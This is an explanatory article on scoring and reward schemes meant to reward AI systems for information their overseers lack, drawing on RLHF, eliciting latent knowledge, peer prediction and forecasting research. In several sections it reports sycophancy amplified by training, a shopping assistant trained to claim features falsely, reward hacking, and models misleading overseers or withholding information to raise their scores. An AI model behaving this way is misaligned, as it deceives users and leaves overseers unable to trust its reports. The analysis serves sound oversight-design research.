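# Rewarding AI systems for information their overseers did not already have

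## The problem of rewarding answers an overseer cannot check

Developers train AI systems partly by reward. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, writes answers to a prompt, an overseer grades them, and training makes highly graded answers more likely. The overseer may be a human rater, a crowd of users or another model. When people do the grading, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Training by reward works well when the overseer can readily recognise a good answer, but it runs into trouble when the system has information the overseer lacks, because the overseer then cannot directly tell which answer deserves the reward.

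One family of reward schemes addresses this problem by rewarding what an answer adds to a baseline, which is a belief or answer available before the system reported anything. Baseline-relative scoring compares a forecast with an earlier one once the outcome is known. Peer prediction scores participants' reports against one another. The Bayesian truth serum rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the crowd predicted, and the related "surprisingly popular" rule picks such an answer as the crowd's verdict. Statisticians and economists devised most of these schemes for people, such as weather forecasters and survey respondents, and researchers now apply them to language models. All of them face the question of whether the reward draws out knowledge the overseer lacked or only teaches a system to disagree.

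### Why approval favours what the overseer already believes

Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) considers a language model that says breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. If asked whether this is really true, the model would probably reply that it is a superstition, so in some sense it has the right answer available. Suppose a rater grades a long list of the model's answers, approving the true ones and rejecting the false ones, but believes the superstition and approves that answer too. The rule "say what the rater thinks is true" now fits every grade, while "tell the truth" fits all but one, and training favours the rule that fits best. A rater who made no mistakes would be only slightly better off, because both rules would fit the grades equally well.

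If nine in ten raters believe the superstition about mirrors, and an approved answer receives a reward of 1 and a rejected one 0, the true answer receives 0.1 on average and the false one 0.9. The model can therefore maximize its reward by predicting what raters believe, without using any information about mirrors.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) named the two rules in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagined an AI guarding a diamond in a vault full of cameras, with an added component, the reporter, that answers people's questions about what is going on. A "direct translator" converts the AI's own understanding of events into human terms. A "human simulator" answers with what a person watching the video would conclude. The human simulator reproduces any mistakes made by the people who label the training data, while the direct translator does not, so training favors the simulator.

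In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) express the gap between the value of an AI's behaviour and the feedback it receives as two sums. The behaviour's value to a person is the sum, over all the features the person cares about, of how far each feature is present times how much the person values it. An evaluator's feedback is the same sum, except that it uses how far the evaluator *believes* each feature is present. The paper cites an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand had to grasp a ball. Evaluators watched video, and a hand hovering in front of the ball sometimes looked as if it held it. If a grasp has a value of 1, hovering has a value of 0 but gets feedback of 1 when evaluators mistake it for a grasp.

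Training amplifies a small bias of this kind. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses an idealised version of RLHF in which training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the training pressure, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. If a model endorses a user's false belief half the time, and every endorsing answer scores one point above every correcting answer, the endorsement rate rises to 73% at β = 1 and 95% at β = 3. With the same rewards, a model that starts out endorsing the false belief only 1% of the time rises to about 3% at β = 1. Shapira and colleagues observe that a confident base model is largely protected in this way. At β = 3, however, the same model reaches 17%.

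Evidence from 2025 and 2026 mostly bears this out. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because it flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this partly to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a shopping assistant for user satisfaction. Where it had no information on the feature a shopper wanted, it claimed that the product had the feature in 84.5% of cases, up from 20.9% before training. Where it had information that the feature was missing, the rate rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. Estimates of the model's internal beliefs suggested that training had weakened its tendency to report the truth more than its ability to recognize it. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two models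 on the approval of simulated customers, voters and social media users, and harmful or misleading content rose in nine of ten comparisons (one model's social media disinformation fell). Using an AI overseer does not by itself prevent the problem. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on the approval of a weaker model, and its reward rose while its accuracy in mathematics fell. Shapira and colleagues found that public reward models, which stand in for human raters during training, scored agreement above correction on a minority of prompts containing a user's false belief, roughly 30 to 40%. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) found only a slight preference for validation among human raters. In three sets of preference data, people chose the more validating answer more often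 than the less validating one by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and often where agreement was the right response.

### Report, baseline and check

Schemes that try to do better than rewarding approval all need three parts. The *report* is the answer or probability the system gives. The *baseline* is subtracted from the reward so that the system earns nothing for telling the overseer what the overseer already had. The *check* is something outside the report that the system does not control and that is correlated with the truth.

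| Scheme | Report | Baseline | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline-relative scoring | A probability | The overseer's or a crowd's earlier forecast | What later happened |
| Peer prediction | An answer | The probability of a peer's answer without the report | The peer's answer |
| Bayesian truth serum | An answer, and a prediction of how others will answer | The share the crowd predicted for that answer | The share who gave it |

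*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) adapts peer prediction to language models and combines all three in one formula: log Pr(peer's answer | report) − log Pr(peer's answer). The first term rises when the report helps a third model, the expert, predict the peer's answer. The second term is the log probability the expert gives that answer without the report.

The scheme needs both the baseline and the check. Without the baseline, a system can keep earning rewards for true statements that everyone already accepts, and if there is no check, it can earn them for saying anything that differs from the baseline. The best check is the truth that emerges later, but it may come years late or never, so other participants' answers are used instead. They are a weaker check because participants can share a mistake, in which case the scheme rewards answers that repeat it.

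### The basic terms, on one example

Suppose an overseer and a model both start with a probability of 0.80, the *prior*, that a widely accepted claim is true. The model then reads a document that indicates the claim is false, and documents of this kind are right nine times in ten. The document is the model's *signal*, which means the evidence or private answer that a participant holds before deciding what to report. The probability that the claim is true and the document is wrong is 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.08, and the probability that the claim is false and the document is right is 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.18. The model's probability that the claim is true therefore falls to 0.08/0.26, or about 0.31, which is the *posterior*. The overseer has not read the document and still gives the claim a probability of 0.80.

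Schemes that compare participants with each other usually assume a *common prior*, meaning that everyone starts from the same probabilities and differs only in the signals they receive. A second model that began at 0.80 and read a document pointing to "true" would end at 0.97, and the whole difference between 0.31 and 0.97 would then come from evidence. This is a strong assumption. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) argue in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* that it holds automatically when the participants are repeated samples from a single model. Qiu and colleagues call it unrealistic for models trained on different data, and instead prove an approximate guarantee for large and varied pools.

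The *log score* of a forecast is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred. The overseer's probability of 0.80 scores ln 0.80 = −0.22 if the claim is true and ln 0.20 = −1.61 if it is false. Higher scores are better, and the best possible score is zero.

The log score is a *proper scoring rule*. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a rule as proper when forecasters maximise their expected score by reporting what they believe, and as strictly proper when no other report does as well. The model in the example assigns "false" a probability of 0.69. Reporting 0.69 gives it an expected log score of −0.62. Exaggerating to 0.90 lowers this to −0.78, and repeating the overseer's 0.20 lowers it to −1.18. If the score were instead the probability placed on the outcome, reporting 0.69 would score 0.57 on average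 and reporting complete certainty would score 0.69, so the forecaster would do best to exaggerate. The Brier score, a penalty equal to the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome (0.04 for a forecast of 0.80 on something that happens), is also strictly proper, as *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) notes.

Subtracting a fixed baseline from a proper score leaves it proper, because the amount subtracted does not depend on the report, but dividing the score can make it improper. Weather forecasters have long used "skill scores", which divide the improvement over a reference forecast, such as the historical average for the date, by the improvement a perfect forecast would have made. Gneiting and Raftery point out that such ratios are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper.

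*Mutual information* measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, averaged over the possible outcomes. A claim with a prior probability of 0.80 has 0.72 bits of uncertainty, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. A document that is right about the claim nine times in ten reduces that uncertainty by 0.36 bits, about half, while a document whose answer was decided by a coin toss doesn't reduce it at all.

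In game theory, an *equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which no participant gains by changing its own while the others keep theirs. Suppose the overseer gives two models a reward of 1 each whenever their answers match, and each model has its own document that is right nine times in ten, with independent errors. If both report what their documents indicate, they match 82% of the time, and neither can raise its expected reward by changing strategy alone. This is a *truthful equilibrium*, with an expected reward of 0.82 each. If both ignore their documents and always answer "true", they match every time and receive 1.00 each, but the overseer learns nothing. This is an *uninformative equilibrium*. Rewarding agreement alone therefore rewards uninformative answers more than truthful ones, a defect that the designers of peer prediction have had to work around.

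### Hidden knowledge and manufactured contrarianism

*Hidden knowledge* here means true information that a system holds and its overseer does not. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) uses the phrase for the gap between what a model encodes internally and what its outputs express. On about 1,700 factual questions, a simple classifier applied to three models' internal states ranked right answers above wrong ones more reliably than the models' output probabilities did, with an average relative gap of 40%. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer first even though the model had not produced it in any of a thousand attempts. Reward training works on answers that a model produces, so even a well-designed scheme would have nothing to reinforce in such cases.

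*Manufactured contrarianism* is disagreement with the baseline that comes from the reward rather than from any signal. From the outside, it can look the same as hidden knowledge. If the example is extended to 1,000 separate claims, each with a prior of 0.80, an overseer who accepts them all is correct on 800. One model reads a document on each claim that is right nine times in ten, and dissents whenever the document points to "false", which happens 260 times. Another model reads nothing and dissents on 260 claims picked at random.

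| Out of 1,000 claims | Model with a signal | Model without one |
|---|---|---|
| Dissents from the overseer | 260 | 260 |
| Dissents that are correct | 180 | 52 |
| Correct answers in total | 900 | 644 |
| Information per answer about the truth | 0.36 bits | 0 bits |

Both models agree with the overseer on 740 answers and disagree on 260, so rewarding either agreement or disagreement gives them the same score. But an overseer who starts with 800 right answers would have 900 after adopting the first model's answers and only 644 after adopting the second's.

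A single case also cannot settle whether a model is informed, because the informed model makes an honest mistake in 80 of its dissents and the uninformed one is right by luck in 52 of its own. One correct dissent favours the model being informed by about 3.5 to 1, and three out of three favour it by about 41 to 1. Telling the two models apart requires a track record against some check, and the weaker the check, the longer the record has to be.

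The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a proposal to discourage human simulators by rewarding reporters whose answers are hard to predict. The counterexample is a reporter that uses the AI's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick a story consistent with what the human can see. Its answers vary as the reward requires but convey nothing about what really happened. Working systems face a similar risk. Mytsyk and colleagues used the Bayesian truth serum as a training reward to make a model less sycophantic, and they conjecture that it works because it favors rarer answers. Their model became more accurate under user pressure as well as more independent, which suggests that its dissent drew on something it knew, but rewarding rarity does not guarantee this.

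## Scoring an answer by how much it improves on a baseline

Sometimes an overseer can check an answer against the truth, for example by comparing a rain forecast with the next day's weather or a model's exam answer with the answer key. The remaining task is to subtract from the reward any credit for what the overseer already knew.

The *relative log score* measures improvement on a baseline as ln(q/b), where q is the probability the system gave to what happened and b is the probability the baseline gave to it. This equals the system's log score minus the baseline's. A system that repeats the baseline scores zero, and one that gave the outcome a higher probability than the baseline scores above zero. The score is measured in nats, each about 1.44 bits.

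### Why honesty is still the best report

Suppose the system believes that outcome i has probability pᵢ and reports qᵢ, while the baseline gives it bᵢ. The system's expected score splits into two parts:

Σ pᵢ ln(qᵢ/bᵢ) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/bᵢ) − Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

Each sum on the right is a *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero when the two match and positive otherwise. The report q appears only in the last sum, D(p‖q), which is the expected score a system loses by reporting something other than its belief p. A system that cannot influence the baseline therefore does best by reporting p, and its expected score is then D(p‖b), the divergence between its belief and the baseline.

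Take an overseer who gives a claim a probability of 0.6 and a model that believes 0.9. An honest report has an expected score of 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4) = 0.365 − 0.139, or about 0.226 nats. The same sum gives the other cases:

| Model believes | Model reports | Expected score in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | +0.226 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | +0.082 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | −0.311 |

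Exaggeration costs the informed model most of its gain, and a model with nothing to add does best by agreeing with the overseer.

These expectations are based on the model's own beliefs. If it sincerely believes 0.9 but such claims turn out true only 60% of the time, it loses 0.311 nats on average, as a bluffer would. The score penalises both sincere overconfidence and manufactured contrarianism, but it can't be used to distinguish them. In the earlier example, two models dissent from an overseer on 260 of 1,000 claims, one after reading documents and the other at random. Suppose both give a claim a 31% probability when they dissent and 97% when they don't. Measured against the overseer's 80%, the informed model gains about 0.25 nats per claim, which equals the 0.36 bits of mutual information in its documents, while the uninformed model loses about 0.31 nats.

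Training can improve a model's calibration directly. *Beyond Binary Rewards* trains a model to state its confidence along with each answer, using a reward that gives a point for correctness and subtracts a Brier penalty on the stated confidence. This improved calibration substantially without reducing accuracy. The paper's proof covers bounded proper scores, which excludes the log score. Suppose a model's best answer has a 50% chance of being right. With the Brier penalty, giving that answer with 50% confidence earns 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 on average. With a log score instead, it earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, so the model would do better to give an answer certain to be wrong and state zero confidence, which earns zero.

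The economist Robin Hanson turned the relative score into a kind of market. As Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues (2009) describe it in *Gaming Prediction Markets*, a trader who changes the market's current probability pays the score of the old estimate and receives the score of the new one. Each trader's baseline is therefore the previous trader's estimate. Because each trader receives what the next one pays, the sponsor owes only the difference between the last estimate's score and the first one's. For a yes-or-no question that opens at 50%, this is at most ln 2, or about 0.69, times the stake the sponsor chose.

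### Metaculus's two baselines

The forecasting site Metaculus scores its users in both of the obvious ways, against chance and against each other. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the Baseline score for a yes-or-no question as

100 × (ln P(outcome) − ln 0.5) / ln 2

so that a forecast of 50% scores 0 and a perfect one scores 100. The divisor is a constant, which keeps the score proper. A forecaster who believes 80% and says so gets +68 if the event happens and −132 if it doesn't, for an expected +28.

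The Peer score uses the other forecasters as the baseline instead of chance. It is 100 times the average difference between one forecaster's log score and everyone else's, or 100 × ln(p/g), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome and g is the geometric mean of the probabilities the others gave it. The scores of all participants on a question sum to zero. Metaculus accepts forecasts only between 0.1% and 99.9%, so Peer scores on yes-or-no questions currently range from −691 to +691.

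Neither score fully isolates the information a forecaster adds to what an overseer already had. Someone who copies a well-calibrated crowd forecast of 80% has the same expected Baseline score, +28, as someone who worked it out independently. The Peer score also rewards copying, because Metaculus's Community Prediction, a median weighted toward recent forecasts, does better than the average forecaster. Metaculus therefore hides the Community Prediction for an initial period on many tournament questions. An overseer who wants to reward only new information would have to use the crowd's forecast as b.

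Peer scores allow comparisons between people and AI systems on the same questions. According to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), which summarises eleven Metaculus analyses to May 2026, professional forecasters beat AI systems by a large margin in each quarterly tournament that compared them. Those comparisons used "spot" scores, which count only the forecast in place at a set time.

When a question stays open for months, forecasters can also exploit the timing of its outcome. Metaculus averages a forecaster's score over the life of a question. Its FAQ gives the example of Alex, who has a 20% chance of losing a job this week and, failing that, a 5% chance of losing it at the end of the year. If scoring stopped when the question resolved, Alex could forecast 99% this week and 5% afterwards, and expect 68 points, compared with 36 for forecasting honestly. An early "yes" would give the 99% forecast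 full weight, while a "no" this week would leave it as a small part of a year's average. Metaculus removes this incentive by counting the score as zero from an early resolution to the scheduled close, which changes the expected scores to 56 for the honest forecasts and 48 for the dishonest ones.

### Movement toward the truth, and movement of any kind

Researchers have recently used the relative log score to train language models that answer a question over several turns, running a search or reading a document at each one. Rewarding only the final answer doesn't show which turns helped. An information-gain reward credits each turn with the improvement it brought, so the baseline is the state of knowledge one turn earlier. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026) describes a method called IGPO, in which the reward for a turn is the change in the log probability the model gives to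 the true answer.

Lee, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *PRInTS*, had an agent finish the task many times from just before a step and many times from just after it. They measured the step's gain as the difference in how often the agent reached the right answer. They then trained a small model to predict these gains and choose among an agent's possible next steps, which raised the average accuracy of three agents by 3.9 to 9.3 percentage points.

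These rewards can be computed only when the right answer is known. Hu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward*, start from the idea of rewarding any reduction in the model's uncertainty, which requires no answer key. They sample answers from a model with and without a retrieved document, group the answers that mean the same thing, and compute the entropy of the groups, a measure of how undecided the model is. Because rewarding a fall in entropy can reward a model for becoming confidently wrong, they instead train on ln p(correct answer | document) − ln p(correct answer | no document).

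Suppose a question has two possible answers and a model gives the right one a probability of 0.6. A good document raises this to 0.95 and a misleading one lowers it to 0.05. Entropy falls by 0.47 nats either way, so a reward for lower entropy is the same for both documents. A reward based on the change in the correct answer's log probability is +0.46 for the good document and −2.48 for the misleading one.

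Hu and colleagues combined this gain reward with one for the final answer and tested a 3-billion-parameter model on seven sets of questions. Average accuracy was 29.9% without the gain reward and 34.6% with the best weight on it. The other four weights they tried also improved accuracy, to between 30.4% and 32.7%, but with no clear trend, so some of the 4.7-point improvement at the best weight may be luck.

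A second weakness of rewarding any change in belief is that the change may be about something no one wants to know. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a fair die. Each throw resolves ln 6 (about 1.79) nats of uncertainty, so an agent rewarded for information can keep collecting reward by throwing the die forever. If the agent were instead rewarded for raising the probability assigned to the correct answer to some other question, it would get nothing for the throws.

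Still, rewarding any change, whether or not it is an improvement, can work when combined with a reward for success. In *InfoPO*, Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train assistants to ask users about vague requests, and reward each question by how much the reply changes the assistant's next action. On average, this reward equals the mutual information between the reply and the action. They prove that an assistant needs a minimum amount of this information to identify what a user wants at a given success rate. For example, identifying one of eight equally likely intentions nine times in ten requires at least about 1.56 nats. But the theorem does not show that this much information is enough, and a question also earns the reward when a false reply changes the next action. *InfoPO* adds a reward for completing the task, which gets more weight when attempts differ more in their success. Kong and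 colleagues report results 14 to 16% above those of methods without the information reward.

The model used to measure the improvement also has to stay fixed. *CIGPO* (Dou, 2026) computes the probability of the true answer with a frozen copy of the model, so that the reward for a given document does not change during training. *EDIT* (2026), which trains models to mark exam answers, also reads the model's beliefs from a frozen copy, because a model could otherwise reduce its penalty by changing how its beliefs show up in the measurement, without marking any better.

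In Dou's experiments, a 3-billion-parameter model rewarded only for its final answers reached a score of 0.430 (where 1 means full overlap with the correct answers), then fell to zero when all its output became malformed. With the gain reward added, it reached 0.518. Dou attributes the collapse to every attempt receiving the same penalty, since the training method learns from differences between attempts. The added reward therefore helped at least partly because it varied between attempts. Runs that ended in a correct answer accumulated an average of 4.06 nats, against 2.10 for runs that ended in a wrong one, which is better evidence that the reward tracks useful reading.

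*InfoMem* (2026) rewards a model's notes on a long text by the log probability of the true answer given the notes, minus its log probability without them, and compares successful attempts with one another. When those are attempts at the same question, the term without notes is the same for all of them and cancels, so training would proceed the same way without it. This follows from the derivation above, since a fixed baseline never changes which report is best on a given question. It does change how large the rewards are on different questions, so an overseer who wants a system to spend its effort where the overseer is ignorant has to compare rewards across questions.

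### Paying for persuasion

When no answer key exists, an overseer might measure what it learned by how much it changed its mind. *AI safety via market making* describes a proposal of this kind by the researcher Katja Grace, "How to buy a truth from a liar", in which a liar is paid whenever their information changes the buyer's mind. But a change of mind is evidence that the overseer was persuaded, which only sometimes means that it learned something.

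Suppose an overseer gives a claim a probability of 0.6, while a model gives it only 0.1. The model has a slick argument for the claim that would move the overseer to 0.9, and a dull but sound argument against it that would move the overseer to 0.5. If the reward is the size of the shift, the slick argument earns 0.3 and the dull one 0.1. The overseer could instead wait until the truth is known, then reward the model with the log score of the overseer's belief after the argument minus the log score of its belief before. This rewards only movement toward the truth, so by the model's own estimate the slick argument has an expected score of −1.21 nats and the dull one +0.18. El and Zou trained their models on simulated approval, which did not check whether the movement was toward the truth.

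The checked version still rewards a bad argument as much as a good one if both bring the overseer to the right belief.

Paul Christiano, who had considered Grace's scheme, raised a different objection: a liar who plans ahead would split information into arbitrarily small pieces to collect more rewards. Splitting doesn't increase a reward based on the relative log score, because ln(0.7/0.6) + ln(0.9/0.7) = ln(0.9/0.6). But if the reward is based on the absolute size of each shift, a model could move the overseer up to 0.9, back to 0.6 and up again, and be rewarded for every shift.

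*AI safety via market making* proposes using two models. One predicts what a human will finally think about a question, and the other produces arguments to move the human as far as possible from that prediction. The two alternate until the predictions settle, and developers then keep only the predictor. The arguing model must optimize only for its current step, or it would release information slowly. Lying is supposed to gain it nothing in the end, because it would be rewarded at the next step for exposing the lie. But the method still relies on the human's settled opinion as its check, and the paper acknowledges that false arguments might convince people more than true ones do, in which case the predictions would settle on the wrong answer.

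### When the system can move the baseline

So far, the system could not influence the baseline. If it can, the score rewards it for keeping the overseer uninformed. Suppose the model that believes 0.9 can talk to the overseer, who is still at 0.6, before anyone records the baseline. If the model shares what it knows, the overseer moves to 0.9 and the model's later report earns zero. If it keeps quiet until then, its report earns 0.226 nats. If it first misleads the overseer into moving down to 0.3, the honest report that follows earns 0.794 nats.

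One remedy is to score the remark too. Moving the estimate from 0.6 to 0.3 has an expected score of −0.568 for a model that believes 0.9, which brings the total back to 0.794 − 0.568 = 0.226. This works only if the scoring penalizes movements in the wrong direction. If a designer drops the negative scores, perhaps to avoid discouraging exploration, the model can again raise its expected total by making the remark first.

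It also depends on nobody else reporting in between. *Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions* (2018) analyses a sequence in which Alice reports, then Bob, then Alice again. Their combined reward depends only on the starting and final estimates, so whatever Bob doesn't earn goes to Alice. If both are honest from Bob's turn onward, Alice's best first report is the one that minimizes Bob's reward.

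Whether this makes Alice hide what she knows depends on how her information relates to Bob's. Suppose each has read a separate document about a claim with a prior of 0.80, and each document is right 90% of the time. Whoever reports first expects 0.248 nats and whoever reports second expects only 0.117, because the second document partly repeats the first, so Alice should report at once. Now suppose a motion passes only if Alice and Bob both vote for it, and each privately knows their own vote, with yes and no equally likely. If Alice reports honestly at the start, she expects 0.216 nats. If she waits until Bob has reported, and he infers nothing from her silence, she expects 0.347, because her vote adds more information about the outcome once his is known.

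Chen and colleagues found the same split for much broader classes of signals. Immediate honesty is the only equilibrium when signals are independent given the truth, as with several customers' experiences of one batch of products. It is not an equilibrium when signals are unconditionally independent and jointly determine the outcome, as votes do. Chen and colleagues suggest discounting the reward for later improvements. Metaculus gets a similar effect by counting the time before a user's first forecast as zero, so users who expect to score above zero can expect a lower score if they wait.

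*Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) offers some evidence on whether language models hold back information. In the study, AI traders received private signals and traded under a logarithmic version of Hanson's rule. In 99% of markets, their public messages were, on average, much shorter than their private reasoning and different in content. This is a loose measure of withholding, since private reasoning tends to be longer anyway, and the traders showed little sign of planning. They revealed more in rounds 3, 6 and 9 even when the market had nine rounds, as if each of those might be the last, but they did not reveal more at their own final trade, when doing so could no longer hurt them. Instructions to think strategically had no effect. The main experiment used models such as GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and more capable models may exploit the same incentive better.

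A system can also raise its score without changing the baseline, by influencing which outcome it has to predict. In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2025) considers an overseer who asks for a forecast of each available action and takes the one that looks best. Suppose the first action succeeds half the time and the second a quarter of the time. If the forecaster reports this honestly, the overseer chooses the first action, and the forecaster's expected log score is −0.69. If the forecaster instead claims that the first action succeeds only 20% of the time, the overseer chooses the second, whose outcome is easier to predict, and the expected score rises to −0.56. Subtracting the score of a fixed 50% baseline does not remove the incentive to misreport, because the expected scores become 0 for the first action and +0.13 for the second.

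Hudson's solution is to subtract the score of another forecaster answering the same questions, as Metaculus's Peer score does. If both forecasters know the true probabilities, switching to a more predictable action raises both scores equally, so neither gains. In a simple simulated environment, training on this difference prevented the manipulation and removed it from models that had already learned it. However, the main theorem assumes that the forecasters are equally well informed. If one knows more than its rival, its expected score is the divergence between the true probabilities and the rival's forecast, so it still gains by steering the overseer toward the actions its rival understands least.

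## Rewards that make disagreement pay without knowledge

An overseer who wants only new information might give a model a reward of 1 when the model is right and the overseer is wrong, and 0 otherwise. This resembles the scores in the previous section, but it makes constant disagreement the best strategy. If the model assigns an 80% probability to the overseer being right about a yes-or-no claim, agreeing earns nothing and disagreeing earns 0.2 on average. At 99%, disagreeing still earns 0.01 on average. The model therefore does best by disagreeing on every claim, whatever information it has, so its answers carry no information.

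### Charging for wrong dissent

The scheme lacks a cost for dissenting wrongly. If a wrong dissent costs c, and the model puts the chance that the overseer is wrong at e, then dissenting earns e − c(1 − e) on average. Agreeing still earns zero, so dissent pays only when

e > c/(1 + c)

The earlier example of 1,000 claims, 800 of them true, shows the effect of different penalties. The informed model estimates a 69% chance that the overseer is wrong when its document points to "false" and about a 3% chance when it points to "true". The uninformed model estimates 20% for every claim.

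| Penalty c | Dissent pays above | Informed model: dissents | Informed model: correct answers | Uninformed model: dissents | Uninformed model: correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1,000 | 200 | 1,000 | 200 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 260 | 900 | 1,000 | 200 |
| 1 | 50% | 260 | 900 | 0 | 800 |
| 3 | 75% | 0 | 800 | 0 | 800 |

Any penalty between 0.25 and 2.25 removes the uninformed model's incentive to disagree but preserves the informed model's. With a penalty of 1, the reward equals the model's accuracy minus the overseer's. The original scheme is the same reward with negative values replaced by zero.

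Even a well-chosen penalty leaves a model unrewarded for reporting weaker evidence. If a document lowers a claim's probability from 0.80 to 0.60, a model facing a penalty of 1 should still agree with the overseer, whereas the relative log score would reward the model for reporting 0.60.

Paying c for a correct agreement sets the same threshold as charging c for a wrong dissent. *Optimising collective accuracy among rational individuals in sequential decision-making with competition* (Mann, 2022) uses a reward of this kind to stop voters from copying each other. In the model, voters choose between two options one after another. Each sees the earlier votes and has private evidence that alone would make it right with probability q. If every correct vote earns 1, later voters rationally follow earlier ones, and a few early mistakes can lead the whole group to the wrong option. Mann instead divides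 the reward for a correct vote by q/(1 − q) once for each earlier vote for the same option.

With q = 2/3, each earlier vote for an option halves the reward for correctly choosing it. After two votes for option A, A is 80% likely to be right, but a correct vote for it earns only 0.25. Before the third agent considers its own evidence, a vote for either option therefore has an expected reward of 0.2, so that evidence decides its vote. This helps an overseer who will count the votes, because each one adds separate evidence. It would not suit an overseer who acts on the third agent's answer alone, since that agent will vote for B on slight evidence while still thinking A more likely.

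*Optimal incentives for collective intelligence* (Mann and Helbing, 2016) proposes a reward that appears to work without any penalty. It rewards a correct prediction only when fewer than half of the other agents are also correct. In the paper's model, up to 10,000 factors determine an outcome, and each agent watches one factor. When every correct prediction gets the same reward, almost all agents watch the most important factor. When correct agents split a fixed prize, about 90% of the factors go unwatched, and the majority is right only about 65% of the time with 10,000 factors. Under the minority reward, agents spread across all the factors in proportion to their importance, and the majority is right almost every time.

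But the agents in this model choose only which factor to watch and always vote as it indicates, so the reward can't train them to dissent dishonestly. By the calculation at the start of this section, an agent free to choose its vote would vote against whatever majority it expected.

### Contests with a single prize

A contest that rewards only the most accurate forecaster also doesn't penalise being wrong, because the worst entry earns the same as the second best. Sempere and Lawsen criticised Metaculus tournaments for this, because forecasters could improve their chances of reaching the few paid places by distorting their probabilities.

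Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024), in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, analyse a contest to forecast a single event. An expert knows the event's probability, a rival knows nothing about it, and the forecast closer to the outcome wins. If the event has a 20% chance and both report honestly, the expert says 20%, the rival says 50%, and the rival wins 20% of the time. If the rival instead tosses a coin to choose between 0% and 100%, it beats the honest expert half the time. The expert then does best by exaggerating too. In equilibrium, the expert reports 0% and the rival still tosses a coin, winning 35% of the time.

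Scoring many events can reverse the distortion rather than restore honesty. A forecaster who is well ahead is less likely to suffer a surprise defeat if they report closer to their rivals' forecasts. Monroe and colleagues show this for an expert who is 90% confident about each event and whose rivals report about 50% on everything. With 32 or more events, the expert wins more often by reporting 70% than by reporting anything close to 90%, so the winning reports understate what the expert knows. Monroe and colleagues also prove that two forecasters will be roughly honest if each is unsure enough about the outcomes and about which of them is better.

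*The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) studies a contest in which a very large number of forecasters predict a quantity such as economic growth. They share some information, and each also has a private signal. An honest forecast is a weighted average of the two. If the shared information points to growth of 2%, a forecaster's private signal points to 4%, and both are equally reliable, the honest forecast is 3%.

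The expected prize for a forecast is the probability that it is right, divided by the number of others who will be right with it. The probability is highest at the honest forecast and almost flat around it, so a small move away barely lowers it. The number of rivals who would share the prize falls steadily with distance from the common 2%, because everyone's forecast leans toward that figure. Moving a forecast slightly away from the common information therefore raises the expected prize.

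In equilibrium, each forecaster gives the private signal a weight of

C = (√(τ² + 4ντ) − τ) / 2ν

where τ is the precision of the private signal (one divided by its variance) and ν is the precision of the common information. The honest weight is τ/(τ + ν). When the two precisions are equal, the weight rises from 0.50 to 0.62, and the forecast in the example moves from 3% to about 3.24%.

The exaggeration is proportionally greatest when forecasters know least. If private signals have only a hundredth of the precision of the common information, the honest weight on them is about 0.01 and the contest weight is about 0.095. The spread of honest forecasts would then be only a tenth of the uncertainty about growth, while the spread of contest forecasts would be 96% of it. Ottaviani and Sørensen note that with no private signals at all, forecasters choose at random from the whole range that the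 common information allows. Their disagreement then reflects no private knowledge, but from the outside it looks almost the same as disagreement among forecasters who know a little.

### When exaggeration helps the crowd

Forecasters who exaggerate their private information can make a crowd's average forecast more accurate. *The Wisdom of Competitive Crowds* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Pfeifer, 2013) compares the average forecast in a winner-take-all contest with the average of honest forecasts from the same people. Each forecaster receives one signal that everyone shares and one private signal. In the contest, forecasters randomise their reports when private signals are highly correlated and follow a fixed rule otherwise. In both cases they exaggerate their private information, and their average forecast is more accurate than the honest average.

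The reason is that averaging honest forecasts gives the common information too much weight. Peker (2022), in *Incentives for self-extremized expert judgments to alleviate the shared-information problem*, explains that each honest forecaster gives it the weight that suits a single forecast. Averaging cancels the independent errors in the private signals, but not the error in the common information, which is the same in every forecast. When forecasters exaggerate, the common information gets less weight in the average.

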